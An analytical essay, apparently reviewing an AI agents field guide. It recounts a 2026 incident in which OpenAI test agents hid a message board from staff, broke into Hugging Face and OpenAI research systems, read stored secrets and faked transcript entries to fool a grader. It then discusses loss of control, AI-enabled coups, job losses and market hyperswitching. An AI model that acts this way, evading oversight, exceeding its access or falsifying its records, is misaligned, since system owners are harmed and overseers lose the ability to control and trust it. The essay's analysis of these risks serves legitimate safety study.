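The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the following days, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

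| 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other in the software service and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | Staff traced an alert to the test and let it continue |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted testing |
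| July 8–10 | Built a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect it |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and locked them out |
| July 13–19 | Broke into OpenAI's research systems | An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–25 | | OpenAI connected the two break-ins and shut down the research model |

The attack ended partly through luck. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that the company still did not know which model was behind it. Commercial AI models had refused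 to help analyze the attack because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a downloadable model.

METR's account has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the reading, had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model slanted its analysis. The broad outline of the account is still well supported, because it rests on the agents' own messages and on transcripts that covered over 90% of their activity on the message board.

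### Malfunction or loss of control?

The incident does not meet the guide's definition because there was a clear path to regaining control. The agents recruited others that OpenAI had already started, rather than copying themselves to computers elsewhere, and staff could end the tests and lock away the model once they understood what was happening. However, OpenAI did not know for 11 days that agents had rebuilt their message board, and for much of that time nobody controlled what they did. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a leftover version from the same model family on July 29, nine days after it had identified the problem.

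Skeptics can explain most of this without rogue AI. OpenAI had rewarded similar cheating in training, and it gave very persistent agents impossible tasks, reduced their safeguards and connected them to a shared service. Its staff let the test continue after an alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) states this reading in its title. OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. If so, the remedies are the restricted access and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor already recommend. According to the guide itself, loss of control seemed unlikely given agents' abilities in 2025, and in 2026 Kraprayoon still thought it unlikely with early cyber-capable agents.

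An essay on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, replies that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as a mostly ordinary one. The best evidence for this is that agents found ways around OpenAI's repairs, which a faulty program would not look for. After the July 4 outage, OpenAI made the ordinary repairs, but within about a day of the tests restarting, agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet.

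The agents also worked on falsifying the records that people would need to regain control. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked entries. The fakes METR found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the grader rather than people, but a falsified record can mislead people too. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity by one of METR's three investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

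That last judgment goes further than the evidence, but serious loss of control now looks like a real prospect. OpenAI regained control because the agents were running on its own computers and it was willing to stop them. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but could not shut them down, and it did not know who could. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If someone ran such agents on rented machines in several countries and then lost track of them, it would be much less clear how to regain control.

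METR did not study whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could test this by repeating the test in a sealed copy of its network, with its normal safeguards on and an easy way for agents to report that a task is impossible. If the agents then stopped breaking out, bad test conditions would explain most of what happened in July. If they continued, fixing those conditions would not be enough. A harder trial would let agents in a sealed network obtain computing power and copy themselves, while a separate team tried to remove every copy without being told where they were. If the team failed, that would be much stronger evidence for rogue replication than a high score on any single step.

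Gradual loss of control needs a different test. A bank or government department could switch off its agents for a week every year and record what its staff could still do and what the week cost. If the cost kept rising until managers were afraid to repeat the exercise, the organization would be losing its ability to take back control, even if every agent had followed its instructions.

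## Job losses, concentrated power and unstable markets

Agents could also cause harm while working as intended, because there are so many of them. Call center workers replaced by agents at one company can look for similar work elsewhere, but not if every company replaces its staff within a few years. The Field Guide covers three such risks in about a page: mass unemployment, concentrated power and unstable markets. It doesn't estimate how likely they are or how much damage they would do, and it leaves out most of the steps that would lead to them.

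### Why agents might replace workers

According to the French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase the demand for labor.

Agents are more likely to replace workers than software that only assists them, because agents can finish a task without a person. Suppose a company employs 300 people to answer calls. If software lets each person handle twice as many calls, the company needs only 150 people, but a doubling of calls would restore all 300 jobs. If agents handle two-thirds of the calls alone, the company needs 100 people, and calls would have to triple to restore all 300 jobs. If agents handle 90%, calls would have to grow tenfold.

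*Where will call center workers go*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that the number of calls to answer is more or less fixed, and that people charge $2 to $10 per call while AI agents will cost pennies. The guide cites a similar estimate from METR in 2024, which found that on tasks both people and agents do well, an agent cost about a thirtieth of the median hourly wage of an American with a bachelor's degree.

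In other industries, lower costs could lead to lower prices and more sales. But about 7,000 French firms surveyed by the Banque de France expected generative AI to bring greater productivity gains over the next three years, a moderate loss of jobs and no significant fall in their own prices (Genre and Parpais, 2026). If prices stay the same, customers have no new reason to buy more, and most of the savings will probably go to the companies' owners.

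### What happened at Klarna

The guide cites Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, as its example of agents doing people's jobs. Klarna introduced an AI customer service assistant in February 2024 and said the assistant did the work of about 700 full-time employees, with no loss of customer satisfaction.

In May 2025, the month after the guide appeared, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, which led to "lower quality," and that customers would always be able to reach a person. The reversal was small. Ivanova reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (2025) that the new service had two freelance agents and that Klarna still did not replace employees who left.

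By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025). Yet the company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Both figures can be right, because Klarna's active users grew by 32% over the same year, so its cost per user fell by about 10%, a real but modest saving. The Information had already called the savings in Klarna's stock market filing "pitifully small." Those savings included $39 million from the assistant in 2024.

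Klarna's total staff fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* attributes this to a hiring freeze and people leaving voluntarily, though CX Dive also mentions layoffs. A company can evidently shrink a lot even when its agents cannot do all of the work. Much of the job loss then falls on people the company would otherwise have hired, whom layoff counts do not include.

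### Signs of job losses in 2026

American payroll records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6%. Companies hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

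The same study comes close to testing whether autonomy matters. It uses records of Claude use to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to the AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing tasks over was most common, but there was no similar decline where working with the AI was most common. However, the records only classify requests to one company's AI and do not show which employers deployed agents or whether those employers then hired fewer people.

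Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused the gap. When they accounted for how many workers in each occupation had been to college, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrank from about 18 percentage points to nine. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed. Their evidence, like the payroll records, shows that exposed occupations were already following a different path before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this earlier difference had largely disappeared by November 2022, and that the new gap kept widening long after interest rates, another suspected cause, had peaked.

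In France, permanent hiring of young people also fell more in exposed occupations, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer people were leaving their jobs too, and total employment did not differ significantly between companies that used AI intensively and other companies. When fewer employees leave, there are fewer vacancies to fill, so some of the drop in contracts may not reflect lost jobs. That cannot be the whole explanation in the United States, where the number of young people working in exposed occupations also fell.

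Call centers should provide the clearest evidence of job losses, because AI agents can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier. The timing is consistent with AI replacing workers, but a worldwide headcount cannot separate the effect of AI from that of weaker demand or other changes in the industry.

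The outsourcing industry in the Philippines, where many foreign companies send this work, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That figure covers more than call centers. AI may be contributing to this growth. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when software overcomes language differences. If so, AI could take call center jobs from rich countries while adding them in Manila.

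Employers' explanations are not much help, because some blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons, as DG Trésor notes. The hiring figures are good evidence that young people in exposed occupations are having a harder time finding work, and reasonable evidence that AI is partly responsible. They are weak evidence about agents in particular, and so far they show no sign of the mass unemployment the guide describes.

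### How agents could concentrate power

The guide suggests that influence could pass to a "coding elite" of software developers, technology executives, investors and machine learning experts, an idea it takes from Alan Chan and colleagues (2023). Money that employers used to pay many workers would go to a few suppliers of agents, who could spend it on politics. Governments that relied on those suppliers might also hesitate to regulate them.

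How much the suppliers gain depends on competition. Suppose an employer replaces 700 people who each earn $50,000, saving $35 million a year. If agents cost a thirtieth as much and several suppliers compete, the price could fall to around $1.2 million, and the employer and its customers would keep the rest. A sole supplier could charge nearly the full $35 million. Creating such an elite would therefore take both widespread use of agents and either a lack of competition or suppliers with some other hold over their customers. Most software developers probably would not belong to it, since software is one of the fields where beginners' jobs look most at risk.

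The guide also describes a political route, based on a theory that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Every leader depends on a "winning coalition," the group whose support is enough to stay in power. In a democracy, that group contains millions of voters, too many to pay individually, so leaders compete by offering things everyone can use, such as roads and schools. A dictator may need only some generals, police and officials, and can buy their loyalty directly.

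Agents could reduce the number of people a ruler depends on by taking over surveillance, censorship and paperwork. For example, a ruler might depend on 100,000 police and officials and pay them $5 billion a year, or $50,000 each. If agents replace 90% of them, the ruler needs to keep only 10,000 people loyal and can pay each of them $500,000 from the same budget. Defecting also becomes riskier. If a rival would also need only 10,000 of the original 100,000, a defector has about a one-in-ten chance of a job under the new ruler.

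The example leaves out the cost of the agents and the limits of software. Agents can read messages and draw up lists of suspects, but without robots, people still have to make the arrests. Each of the remaining 10,000 people would also have more power. A few engineers who could switch off the surveillance system might threaten the ruler more than a mutiny in one police district would have before.

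Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument to democracies in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse. A head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty before an army adopted them. A small group could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons. These scenarios assume that AI becomes much more capable than the systems behind Klarna's customer service, and that institutions adopt it without independent checks.

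Agents could also spread power, if enough people have them. The guide describes personal agents that could choose what their users see online, which large platforms' systems do now, and agents that could help people claim benefits or deal with the law. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, think agents "may be cure as well as cause" of democracy's problems, though they do not expect agents to help by default. They point out that when one side gains an unfair advantage from a new tool in one election, the other side uses the same tool in the next.

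This is a good reply to fears about campaigning but a weaker one to fears about coups, because it holds only if there is another election and the losers can obtain the same tool. Lazar and Cuéllar also cite figures showing 45 countries becoming more autocratic in 2024 and only 19 becoming more democratic. A ruler would face less resistance to replacing officials with agents where courts and legislatures are already weak.

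### Markets in which customers' agents move together

Most people stay with the same bank or insurer for years because comparing offers and filling in forms is tedious. AI assistants could do that work for them. In *Digital Market Perfection* (2019), the legal scholar Rory Van Loo called the possible result hyperswitching, in which assistants move very many customers from one provider to another at once, perhaps for a small difference in price or quality. The guide warns that this could bankrupt companies and cause something like a bank run.

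Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits, keeps $20 billion in cash and has lent or invested the rest. A competitor raises its interest rate slightly, and AI assistants move 30% of the deposits at once. The bank must pay out $30 billion, which is $10 billion more than it has in cash. If it has to sell loans quickly at 80% of their value, it must sell $12.5 billion worth to cover the gap, and it loses $2.5 billion. News of the loss gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to leave than the interest rate did. Deposit insurance would calm people who feared for their savings, but it would not stop an assistant from looking for a better rate.

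The danger comes from many customers leaving a bank at the same time. If a million customers decide independently, and each has a 1% chance of leaving in a given month, about 10,000 will leave, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. A bank can plan for this. But if 300,000 of them use the same assistant, one change in its calculations could make them all leave on the same day.

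Fast switching would also benefit customers. Banks can pay poor rates partly because few customers leave, and assistants would force them to improve or lose business. If customers switched routinely, banks might never fall far enough behind their competitors to lose 30% of deposits in a day. Banks could also hold more cash or offer better rates to customers who agree to give notice before withdrawing, and a central bank could lend to a sound bank while it sold its loans slowly. The risk would probably be highest in the first few years after assistants became common, while banks still relied on customers' inertia.

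Experiments suggest that agents may choose less carefully than this argument assumes. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so sellers gained 10 to 30 times as much from replying quickly as from offering better quality. Agents like these might ignore a slightly better interest rate, but if they share a bias, they could still all move money to a worse bank at the same time.

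Such assistants are only beginning to reach the public. On November 17, 2026, Klarna announced an assistant that finds the best product and price and makes the purchase (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). It went first to a small group of users (EconoTimes, *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of Early Users*, 2026). Buying shoes is also much easier to automate than moving savings, because a bank can require proof of identity or a waiting period before a transfer.

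### Is there time to adapt?

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations will adopt AI slowly, there will be time for people to learn new skills and for governments to change the law. The two point out that electricity did little for factories until owners had spent decades redesigning buildings and retraining workers. They also expect more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI.

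The French survey supports part of this. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI by early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Only 31% of those users, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen productivity gains, according to Genre and Parpais. As Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, companies have been quick to try AI but slow to reorganize around it. The survey covers every kind of generative AI, so even fewer companies probably rely on autonomous agents.

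Competition may shorten the delay. The guide expects competitive pressure, and in an IBM survey that Ivanova cites, 64% of 2,000 chief executives said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they understood the benefits. But only 16% of their AI projects had so far spread throughout the company.

The bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that some harms can come before any transformation. A company can stop hiring beginners as soon as managers expect agents to do the work, long before it reorganizes its work. If it does, young people lose out first, and the company may later run short of experienced staff. Market shocks could also come quickly, since a software update could let an assistant that millions of people already use move money. Replacing police and officials with agents would take longer, but a government that wanted to do it might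 use the time to weaken the courts.

Large employers could test whether agents eliminate jobs by introducing them in randomly chosen offices, comparing hiring by age over several years, and recording which tasks the agents finished alone. Payroll data would still be needed to show whether people those offices did not hire found work elsewhere. To measure concentration of power, legislatures could have auditors count how many people would have to cooperate to carry out an unlawful order, before and after a ministry or police force adopted agents. A sharp fall would support the guide's account of this risk even if nobody had yet given such an order. Bank regulators could ask each large assistant provider how much money its software could move in a day, and compare that amount with the cash that banks keep ready.
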